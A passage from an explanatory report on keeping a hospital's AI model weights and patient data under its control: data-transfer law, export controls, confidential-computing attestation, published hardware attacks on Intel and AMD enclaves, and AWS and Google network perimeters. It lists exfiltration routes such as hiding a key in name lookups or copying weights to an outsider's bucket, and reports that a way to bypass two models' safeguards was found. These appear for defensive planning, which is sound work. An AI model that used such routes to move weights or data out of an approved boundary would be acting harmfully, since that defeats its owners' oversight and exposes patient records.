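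Using a European-owned provider doesn't always avoid the problem. The CLOUD Act can apply to any provider under American jurisdiction, including a European company with an American business. Other countries make such demands too. Canadian police obtained an order in 2024 for data that the French company OVHcloud held on servers in France, Britain and Australia, and an Ontario court declined to revoke the order in September 2025.

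### What European law requires in return

European law, by contrast, restricts foreign governments' access to data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance, although the GDPR's other grounds for transfer still apply. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, has a similar rule for non-personal data. Its Article 32 requires cloud providers to take technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law.

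Where no treaty exists, the Data Act lets a provider comply only if:

- the foreign system requires the order to be specific, reasoned and proportionate
- a foreign court can review the provider's objection
- that court can take into account interests that EU law protects

Even then, the provider must disclose as little as the order allows. It must also tell the customer about the order before complying, unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement. The hospital will rely mainly on the GDPR, because its fine-tuned weights probably count as personal data. If tests showed that the weights were anonymous, they would fall under the Data Act instead.

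Neither law stops an American judge from issuing an order, but under these laws a provider that obeys one legal system may breach the other. This gives the provider a serious reason to fight the order, since the GDPR's maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine still protects the data less than a provider's being unable to comply.

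The EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020*, finalised in June 2021, covers cases in which a European organisation sends personal data to a country whose authorities have excessive powers of access. For backups, the EDPB accepts encryption as an effective safeguard if the organisation encrypts the data before sending it, the algorithm can withstand the foreign state's codebreakers for as long as the data needs protection, and the keys stay solely with the organisation or with somebody it trusts in Europe or another country with adequate protection.

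The sixth case is a cloud provider that needs the data "in the clear" to do its job, as almost any AI service does. The EDPB could not envisage a technical measure that would work in this case. Encrypting the data both in transit and at rest is not enough if the provider has the keys. An external key manager doesn't obviously solve the hospital's problem, because the provider still has readable patient data whenever it runs the model. Confidential computing is an attempt to avoid this by running software in memory that the operator isn't supposed to be able to read.

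The recommendations concern transfers out of the EU, but the hospital keeps its data there. In its *Guidelines 05/2021*, the EDPB considered a European processor with a foreign parent company, where nobody outside the EU has access to the data. Using that processor isn't a transfer merely because foreign law might apply to it, but handing data to the foreign authority would be one. The EDPB expects the customer to assess that risk before signing, so choosing an EU region saves the hospital some paperwork but doesn't remove the need to assess whether foreign law could make its provider disclose the data.

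### EU-US transfers in late 2026

The main legal basis for sending personal data to the United States is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 European Commission decision that American companies protect such data adequately if they join a certification scheme. Transfers to certified companies don't need the extra safeguards in *Recommendations 01/2020*. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

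The EU's highest court struck down the framework's two predecessors because of American surveillance law and the lack of remedies for Europeans. The EU's General Court upheld the current version in September 2025, rejecting the first challenge to it, which was brought by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). His appeal is pending.

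The US Supreme Court created a newer threat to the framework on 29 June 2026, when it decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework, and EU law requires that oversight to be independent. Max Schrems's campaign group, noyb, counted 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision on the framework and argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the whole structure had collapsed. Schrems, who brought down the two earlier agreements, was drafting a new challenge in August.

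Officials on both sides disagree with him. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, told a conference in November that the ruling mainly affects the framework's commercial side and leaves other legal tools for transfers intact, Duball reported. The EDPB was worried enough to ask for a review in July. Klingvall is right that the ruling leaves the part of the framework on government access largely unchanged, but critics never thought that part was sound. The framework is valid law today, but a hospital that depends on it should have a plan for losing it at short notice, as companies lost its predecessors in 2015 and 2020. If it fell, the EDPB's sixth case would again be the main obstacle to sending readable patient data to an American AI service.

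### Microsoft's answer to the French Senate

During an inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025, French senators asked Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. He replied under oath that he could not, and added that it had never happened. He also said that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded.

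The wording of the CLOUD Act probably left him no other truthful answer. Still, his testimony mattered because it put on the public record that neither a contract nor a choice of region can guarantee that data stays under a country's control.

AWS answered similar criticism that summer by saying it had not disclosed to the American government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States since 2020, when it began publishing the figure. That suggests the risk is small in ordinary times, but a hospital planning ten years ahead also has to consider that transatlantic relations could worsen.

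The providers' larger response has been to offer "sovereign" clouds. Journal du Net's *Comparatif : que valent les clouds dits souverains des hyperscalers ?* (2026) found that American providers use the same terms for very different approaches. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with European staff and German operating companies that Amazon owns. It is a separate region, and AWS's *XksProxyConfigurationType* documents external key stores there too. Google and Microsoft also license their technology to European operators. In France, S3NS, controlled by Thales, runs Google's, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. In a third approach, the provider's software runs on machines in the customer's own building. According to *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, Microsoft offers this as Azure Local, for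 work that needs "full customer control" of the physical environment.

| Arrangement | Where the data is | Who can use the wrapping key | What an American order to the provider could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EU region, customer-managed key | EU | The provider's services, under the hospital's policy | Stored and running data |
| The same, with an external key manager | EU | The hospital, at the provider's request | Whatever is already decrypted; otherwise ciphertext |
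| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | EU | Either of the above | The same, if a court finds that Amazon controls its German companies' data |
| American technology run by a European operator | EU | The operator, or the hospital | Probably little data, though the supplier could stop updates |
| Azure Local in the hospital | The hospital | The hospital | Little, unless the hospital sends data or backups to Microsoft |
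| Backup encrypted before upload | Anywhere | The hospital alone | Ciphertext |

European staff and a European subsidiary make secret compliance harder, because more people who answer to European courts would have to take part, but the parent company still owns the subsidiary. Local operators protect the data more, but they depend on a US supplier for new versions and security fixes, which a government can also restrict.

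Governments and regulated industries now consider sovereignty when awarding cloud contracts, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms replace the US giants?* (2026) notes that European providers are growing but remain a fraction of the size of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A hospital that needs GPUs may have fewer options than the marketing suggests.

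The Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 that would sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty for sensitive public work. Tech Times concluded in *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) that no American provider could legally meet the standards because of the CLOUD Act. That is one reading, and lawmakers can still change the proposal. In *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, Heiber (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that shutting out American firms would undermine transatlantic security. An industry group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta commissioned an estimate that the act could cost €115 billion over a decade, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe* (2026). The group has an obvious interest in a high estimate, though moving systems between clouds is certainly expensive.

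### When do encrypted weights count as an export?

American export rules raise a separate problem for companies whose models the government considers sensitive. Here, unusually, the location of the key can settle the legal question. Under section 734.18 of the Export Administration Regulations, sending or storing technology or software abroad is not an export if it meets four conditions:

- The material is unclassified.
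- End-to-end encryption protects it.
- The cryptography meets the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, with sound key management, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China.

Under this rule, "end-to-end" means that the data stays encrypted between the sender's security boundary in one country and the recipient's in another, and that no third party receives the means to decrypt it. An American AI company could keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Frankfurt on these terms if it held the only key. An ordinary customer-managed key would probably not qualify, because the cloud provider's storage service receives the data key. Emailing the key to a colleague abroad could also defeat the exemption. The next section of the regulations requires the same authorisation for handing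 over a decryption key as for the technology itself, if the sender knows that the key will release the technology.

All this matters only for weights that the rules control. In January 2025 the Biden administration created the first such control, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department's export bureau rescinded the rule, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. The difference could matter if a later administration wanted to revive the rule. The rule didn't cover the hospital's open-weight base model.

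### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government next restricted the use of AI models even when their weights stayed in the country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence. The letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

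The concern was a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

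On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's own, but only for Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review of the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

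The order depended on treating a prompt and its answer as an export, and there is a good case against that. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and a user of Fable 5 never sees the weights. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, yet applied its order to all foreigners worldwide.

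The best argument for treating access to a model as a transfer of the model is distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a huge number of the model's answers. If those answers can carry the model's abilities abroad, access resembles a slow transfer. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's compiled code as an export of its source code, even though an engineer with enough time could reconstruct some of the source. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later.

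No arrangement of servers and keys would have satisfied the order, because it restricted access by the user's nationality. Moving the model to Frankfurt would itself have been an export, and a German doctor using it on a server in Virginia would still have been a foreign national. The exemption for encrypted transfers wouldn't have helped either, because it protects data on the way to an intended recipient, and the government wanted to exclude that recipient. A customer that held its own key in Munich would have kept access to its stored conversations but lost access to the model.

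Our hospital's open-weight model would have kept working, because the hospital runs its own copy and the order named only two models. A hospital that relied on Fable 5 for its discharge letters would have needed a replacement the same day. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to identify every internal tool that could call the affected models, including tools that automatically adopt the newest version, and to check their data-handling rules before sending the same work to a different model.

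## What protects the weights while the model is running?

While the hospital's model is running, its weights are readable in the memory of the GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. When the server loads the weights, the data key passes through the main processor's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists four possible readers of a running model: the hypervisor, the host operating system, another customer on the same machine, and anyone with physical access to it.

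An intruder may do better to steal the data key than the weights, because the key is tiny and decrypts any stored copy of the weights file encrypted with it. Erasing the key after use doesn't help if the intruder is already on the machine when the server loads the weights.

Homomorphic encryption could in principle let a server run a language model without decrypting anything, because it allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers and a language model mostly multiplies and adds. For example, a server can add encryptions of 3 and 4 to produce an encryption of 7 without decrypting any of the three. However, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) report in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the method requires up to 10,000 times more computing and storage. At the upper end, an answer that now takes five seconds would take about 14 hours. The method also doesn't stop a dishonest operator from running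 the wrong calculation. The researchers concluded that specially protected hardware is the only practical option for large language models.

### Releasing the key only to approved software

The main processor technologies for confidential computing, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, each shield the memory of a whole virtual machine from the cloud operator. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode extends this protection to the GPU.

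The key policies described earlier admit anyone who presents the right login. With confidential computing, the hospital can instead release its data key, *D*, only to software it has approved, running on genuine protected hardware. A typical exchange has eight steps:

1. The cloud provider starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.
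2. The processor computes a measurement, *m*, of the software it loads. This is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software changes.
3. The GPU starts in confidential mode, blocks the host from its protected memory and encrypts its traffic with the processor.
4. The virtual machine asks the hospital's key service for *D*. The key service replies with a challenge, *c*, a random number that it will accept only once.
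5. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, keeps the private one and asks the processor to sign *m*, *c* and the public key, *p*, together. The result is an attestation report. The GPU signs a report of its own.
6. The key service checks that both signatures trace back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the chips' certificates, that *c* is the number it sent and that *m* is on the hospital's approved list.
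7. If everything matches, the key service unwraps *D* and encrypts it with *p*, so that only the holder of the private key can read it.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them into the GPU.

Suppose a cloud administrator adds a line to the serving program that copies the weights to a disk. The altered program has a different *m*, so the key service won't release the key to it. The administrator can't replay last week's valid report either, because it contains an old *c*. A hospital with many servers could use the design in *C8s* (2026) for clusters of confidential machines. It combines the processor's and GPU's evidence into one report that a central service verifies.

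The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. As the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* points out, an approved program that can export weights can still do so after it passes attestation. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the approved serving program can read everything in the protected memory. The hospital also has to approve a new measurement before every software update, or its clinical system won't restart.

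The measurement also doesn't show which machine is running the software. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can divert a connection so that the client checks a genuine server's report but encrypts its data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The weakness affected Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp, among others. Steps 5 and 7 are supposed to stop a go-between from reading *D*, but the failure of all seven methods is a good reason to ask a supplier for a formal analysis of its exchange.

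### How much slower is a protected model?

Recent measurements range from almost no loss of speed to about 40%. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on Intel processors and NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Wang, Waqas and Smith ran two other models on a single rented H100 for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Asad and Grunseid used the newer B200.

| Source | Hardware and task | Cost of protection |
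|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor, no GPU | About 5–11% fewer tokens per second |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% fewer tokens per second |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, fixed rate of requests | 15–17% fewer tokens per second; first token arrives 22–28% later |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, standard software settings | 30–40% |
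| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as percentages of the slower, protected speed. The table instead shows the losses as percentages of the unprotected speed, which a hospital would want when planning how many GPUs to rent.

The results vary so much because protection slows communication, while the GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed. Asad and Grunseid found that each job the processor sends to a B200 takes at least 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In their test, one step of text generation needed about 181 jobs and took 2.41 times as long with protection on. When they recorded the whole step once and sent it as a single job, it took only 1.04 times as long. Splitting a model across several GPUs adds encrypted traffic between them, and software settings can't entirely remove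 the resulting delay. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, though they also reported the much higher figure for standard settings.

The hospital's model would fit on one B200, which has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so it could avoid traffic between GPUs. The encrypted link carries about 10 gigabytes a second, so loading the weights would take at least 14 seconds. The hospital would need at least two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, and Chrapek and colleagues note that the direct link between H100s is unprotected. They also ran a complete search-and-answer system, including its database, on protected processors, and it ran about 7% slower. The hospital can therefore protect its patient passages as well as its weights with little loss of speed.

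### The Weight Custody Manifest

A company may want customers to run its secret model on their own machines without being able to copy it. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released a draft open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, as saying, "WCM protects the model from the customer."

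The manifest is a file that accompanies the encrypted weights. It binds together:

- the identity of the weights
- the measurements of the serving software allowed to use them
- the hardware evidence that a machine must provide, including GPU evidence where the policy requires it
- the signatures of the builder and of the custodian, who runs the key service

Our hospital could use a manifest to lend its fine-tuned model to a partner hospital. Both hospitals could agree on the serving software, and the key service would release the data key only to a machine that proved it was running that software. Without this control, the partner could copy the weights as soon as its server decrypted them, and our hospital would have only a contract to rely on.

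The standard also covers a server that keeps answering requests after its owner disables a key. A protected program must renew its permission at set intervals, and if the permission lapses, it must stop serving and wipe its key. Siddique acknowledges in the Agentic AI Foundation's article that a change of state in the Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory.

In his demonstration, Siddique first gave the key service an approved measurement, and it released a key. He then gave it the measurement of a modified serving program, with the manifest unchanged, and it released no key because that measurement wasn't on the accepted list.

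Both attestation reports were synthetic, and the key was a placeholder. Pogorelec reported that the public version runs the key service and the protected program in one ordinary Python process and uses no weights or protected hardware. The demonstration therefore shows that the code applies the policy correctly, but gives no evidence that a chip can keep the key secret. The standard's 91 test cases all passed, but they have the same limitation because they rely on synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors, which would be better evidence, but only the company has reported this.

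A valid signature also doesn't prove that a genuine chip made it, because an attacker who had extracted the chip's signing key could make one too. OPAQUE acknowledges this problem and refers to published research on physical attacks.

### Attacks by someone who can open the server

Those attacks exploit a compromise that chip makers made for speed. Intel's first version of protected memory, SGX, could detect tampering with its contents. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, later server designs replaced that system with faster, deterministic encryption. The same content stored at the same memory address under the same key always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can learn to recognise common values. An old encrypted value also remains valid, so somebody can put it back without the processor detecting the change.

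In 2025, researchers published two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, that used a small device on the memory connection to defeat SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel (2025) acknowledged that both could expose the keys that sign attestation reports. That October, another attack, TEE.fail, worked on servers with DDR5, the current type. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) called it cheap and simple and wrote that it takes about three minutes, although the attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail also broke the GPU's attestation, because NVIDIA's system relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine.

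*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a low-cost device that discards some changes to memory, so that the processor reads old data as if it were new. The researchers compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. The device interfered with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD hardware, and on Intel TDX the researchers could also forge attestation reports. An attacker needs control of the server's software as well as access to its memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Getting both would be hard for a burglar but easier for a cloud company's own staff.

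The chip makers mainly reply that they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fell outside the protection its memory encryption offers and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no fix because physical attacks are out of scope. In December 2025, however, AMD released fixes for a different physical attack, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also classed that attack as outside its threat model.

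Schneier objected that physical access is the threat that protected memory is supposed to address. The vendors are right that they had documented the exclusion, but many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud operator, whose staff can open the servers. For our hospital, the technology protects well against an administrator who has only software access, but much less well against one who can also reach the memory. It leaves the provider with less readable data to hand over under a court order, but the hospital still has to trust the provider to control physical access to the servers.

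Intel advises finding out who physically controls a machine before trusting it. The machine's owner can prove control during attestation by identifying the certificates it holds for its own hardware. The hospital should make its key service check this proof. If the service accepted any genuine Intel chip, an attacker could extract a signing key from a second-hand server and use it to sign a false report. Accepting only machines controlled by the hospital's chosen provider would also make it harder to divert a connection.

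A cloud operator may be able to read protected memory without opening the server. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that uses only software, so the chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover it. A malicious host interferes with the chip's internal routing as the machine starts, which leaves critical memory protections inactive. The host can then read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (November 2026) also covers Skyfall, another attack that exposes data in AMD's confidential virtual machines. If a chip maker can fix such a flaw in firmware, the hospital's key service should refuse machines that still run the old version.

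### What the SL5 draft requires of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft standard aims to protect weights against the most capable states, found that current accelerators fall short in three ways. First, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, depend on the processor's protected environment to isolate their memory and verify their code. TEE.fail showed that breaking the processor's protection was enough to break the GPU's attestation. Second, commercial threat models exclude physical attack. Third, no current product prevents a composition attack, in which a compromised host combines several permitted operations to extract data. For example, copying numbers to a temporary area and sending that area's contents to the host might each be legitimate, but together they could leak the weights.

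The draft would require accelerators to have:

- secure storage for their own keys, which the host can't reach
- memory isolation that the accelerator controls and the host can't override
- protection against tampering wherever data is unencrypted, which may include erasing it automatically
- signature checks on all code, including the individual operations that make up a job
- encrypted links to other accelerators

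These measures would work alongside a cap on the data leaving the weight store. The draft suggests two defenses against composition attacks. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations and doesn't require the owner to trust the main processor. An AI company could instead allow only large, combined operations that it has already checked for leaks. This wouldn't require a new chip, but it would make the software harder to write.

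New security features take years to reach a chip, so Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to involve manufacturers during hardware design. They also want buyers to test a sample of accelerators on delivery, for example by checking that the host can't read protected memory. A hospital has little influence over NVIDIA's designs, but it could ask its provider whether anyone has run such tests.

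Outsiders can check only part of NVIDIA's system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent security study, found that the system encrypts the content of commands to the GPU but leaves some information about the command queue readable. The researchers called the system a major step forward but said that its proprietary components make it difficult to analyse. Published descriptions conflict even on the basic question of whether GPU memory is encrypted. *C8s* describes NVIDIA's confidential mode as encrypting it, while Chrapek and colleagues list the H100's memory as unprotected. A buyer worried about physical attack should get a written answer on whether the exact model encrypts its memory.

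### Do Anthropic's security promises cover cloud companies' staff?

AI companies also face the hospital's problem when they run their models in other companies' data centres. In November 2025, a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was breaking its own security policy by doing so. The dispute was about ASL-3, the protections Anthropic applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

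Under the policy then in force, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights, including those by corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude. A critic argued that if a senior executive at one of them backed a theft, an espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights without much difficulty. The critic thought a theft unlikely, estimating a chance of about 6% that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. But Anthropic had promised protection against capable attackers, whether or not they were likely to try.

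In May 2025, Anthropic amended the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The critic took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. By that reading, the exclusion didn't cover employees of Amazon or Google.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment, but said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Another Anthropic employee first called the critic's scenario out of scope. After further discussion, he said he considered cloud employees in scope if they could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he didn't know every detail of how it vetted its partners' controls.

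Another participant defended the cloud companies, arguing that physical access to a server is not the same as access to its contents. This person said that AWS's Nitro servers give no employee any technical means of reading customer data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success.

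The clarification about cloud employees largely confirmed the critic's reading of the policy. The remaining question is whether those employees could extract the weights. Intel's and AMD's refusal to cover physical attacks supports the critic's general point, but the published attacks were on Intel's and AMD's memory protection and don't show that anyone could defeat Nitro. Without public details of how the cloud companies run Claude, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic kept its promise.

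Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version that took effect in July keeps the ASL-3 protections but no longer sets fixed lists of controls for more capable future models. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4. Under the policy, companies bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google and Microsoft both host Claude and develop AI models, so under such a regime Anthropic would no longer recommend protecting weights against either of them.

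## How do network controls keep data inside an approved boundary?

An intruder on the hospital's inference server can read the weights however the hospital manages its keys, but still has to get them off the machine. Network controls limit the ways to do that. The hospital should start with default-deny, which blocks all traffic leaving its cloud network unless a rule allows it. Many office networks instead let computers reach any website that isn't blocked.

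### Six layers around the inference server

The server needs only a few outbound connections. It loads weights from cloud storage, calls the KMS to unwrap data keys, queries the search database, writes logs and fetches software updates. The hospital can allow those connections and block the rest.

The first step is to remove the network's default route. A routing table lists where to send traffic for each range of addresses, and the default route covers every address not on the list, usually by sending the traffic to the internet. Without a default route, the network drops a packet addressed to an intruder's server because no route covers that address.

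This also cuts the server off from storage and the KMS, which normally have public addresses. The hospital reconnects them through private endpoints, which give each service an address inside the hospital's network. The traffic then stays on the cloud provider's network, and the hospital can attach rules to each endpoint.

Software updates come from outside, so the hospital also needs an allowlist, a short list of permitted destinations. A stricter hospital would have staff check updates and copy them into internal storage, so the inference server would need no outside destination.

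Name lookups need a separate control because they can carry data out even when a firewall blocks every direct connection. Before a computer contacts a server by name, it queries a resolver for the address. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it passes the query, along with any data encoded in the name, to a name server that the name's owner controls. Removing the default route may not prevent this, because the cloud's built-in resolver can forward the query itself. A name can be up to 253 characters long, enough to hold the 32-byte data key that decrypts the weights. The hospital should make its servers use a resolver that answers only for names on the allowlist.

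Any remaining outside traffic goes through a proxy. A simple proxy reads the hostname that a program sends when it opens an encrypted connection, then allows or refuses the connection without decrypting it. An inspecting proxy decrypts the traffic to check the full address and the contents of each file, then encrypts it again before sending it on. This second kind holds patients' data in readable form, so the hospital has to guard the proxy as carefully as the records.

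The inspecting proxy checks outgoing traffic against data-loss prevention (DLP) rules. Some rules match patterns, such as the format of the hospital's patient numbers. Others compare outgoing files with fingerprints of known documents, or block whole file types, such as those used for model weights.

| Layer | What it blocks | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| No default route | Direct connections to the internet | Data sent through a permitted cloud service |
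| Private endpoints | Exposure of storage and key traffic to the internet | Copies to a stranger's account in the same service |
| Destination allowlist | Connections to unlisted sites | Uploads to a listed site that accepts them from anyone |
| Restricted name lookups | Data hidden in the names of unlisted sites | Little, if the list is short |
| Inspecting proxy | Uploads to the wrong place on a permitted site | Files that the sender encrypted first |
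| DLP rules | Recognisable records and files | Reworded, reformatted or encrypted data |

### A permitted address can lead to a stranger's account

The second row of the table describes the most serious weakness in an allowlist. The hospital has to let its server reach Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, because the weights are stored there, but other AWS customers store files in S3 too. An intruder on the hospital's server could use the login for their own AWS account to copy the weights into their own bucket (a named storage container). The allowlist would permit the transfer because it allows S3, and the traffic would go through the hospital's own private endpoint. The hospital's staff permissions wouldn't apply either, because the login isn't one of the hospital's.

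Checking the hostname isn't a reliable way to tell which S3 bucket a request is for. S3 accepts addresses with the bucket's name in either the hostname or the path, and only a decrypting proxy can read the path.

The rule therefore has to check who is calling and who owns the destination. AWS calls this a data perimeter in a guide first published in 2023. It allows a request only if three conditions hold together:

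trusted identity ∧ trusted resource ∧ expected network

A trusted identity is one of the hospital's own users or programs, or an AWS service working for the hospital. A trusted resource is one the hospital owns or AWS operates for it. An expected network is the hospital's cloud or office network, or a network AWS uses on the hospital's behalf. According to AWS, a request must meet these conditions and also be allowed by the ordinary permissions.

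Customers enforce the conditions with three kinds of policy. A service control policy limits what the hospital's own identities can do, wherever they are. A resource control policy limits who can use the hospital's buckets and other resources. An endpoint policy limits which requests can pass through a private endpoint, whoever sends them.

| Attempt | Policy that can refuse it |
|---|---|
| An engineer uses a hospital login to copy weights to a personal bucket | Service control policy, because the hospital doesn't own the bucket |
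| An intruder on the server uses an outside login to copy weights to an outside bucket | Endpoint policy, because neither belongs to the hospital |
| A thief uses a stolen hospital login from home | Service control policy, because the network is unexpected |
| An outsider reads a bucket that somebody has made public by mistake | Resource control policy, because the caller is a stranger |

The endpoint policy has to name the hospital's organisation and require both the caller and the destination to belong to it. AWS warns against a rule that only checks whether the two belong to the same organisation, because an intruder could pass by using a login and a bucket from the same outside organisation.

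### Gaps in the AWS perimeter

Several AWS features work by crossing the perimeter, so the hospital needs exceptions for them. For example, AWS's logging service writes to the hospital's bucket under an identity that belongs to AWS. Service control policies don't apply to such identities. Resource control policies can restrict some of them, but not the "service-linked roles" that certain AWS services use inside a customer's account.

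A broad exception to network controls can let data leave the approved boundary. Amazon Athena, a tool for searching stored data, can use an employee's permissions to write its results to a storage bucket owned by anyone. If a hospital exempted every request that AWS services make on behalf of its staff, an insider could use Athena to send patient records to an outside bucket. AWS advises naming the specific services that need an exemption.

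Sharing is harder to catch because the hospital's data doesn't have to pass through its network. AWS lets a customer share a snapshot of a server's disk with another account or make it public. An employee who does this meets all three conditions, as a trusted identity changing a trusted resource from an expected network. An outside account can then copy the disk. The hospital can forbid everyone except a few administrators from sharing snapshots. The hospital's customer-managed key also helps, because the outside account would need permission to unwrap the snapshot's data key.

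AWS can run SageMaker AI Studio notebooks, which data scientists use to write and test code, on a network that AWS owns instead of the hospital's. If an engineer fine-tunes the hospital's model in such a notebook, the model may have none of the six layers protecting it. The hospital should require its staff to run notebooks inside its own network and check that they do.

Laptops can also take data outside the boundary. AWS gives the example of an employee who downloads data at work, joins a public Wi-Fi network and uploads the data to a personal bucket. A permanently connected VPN reduces this risk by routing the laptop's traffic through the employer's network, but AWS acknowledges that it isn't foolproof. Virtual desktops are safer because the data stays on a machine in the cloud and the laptop only displays that machine's screen.

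The hospital may also need to allow downloads without a login, since many software packages are stored in public S3 buckets. A download request can carry a little data out in the name of the requested file, so the endpoint policy should list the exact buckets allowed. If staff need to browse buckets whose names can't be predicted, AWS suggests giving them a separate endpoint, away from the other systems.

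### Google's service perimeters

Google's VPC Service Controls uses a single boundary instead of combining three kinds of policy. The customer places chosen cloud resources inside a service perimeter. Those resources can communicate freely with each other, but requests to Google Cloud services across the perimeter fail unless the customer has written a rule allowing them. Without such a rule, for example, copying data between two storage buckets fails if one is inside the perimeter and the other is outside.

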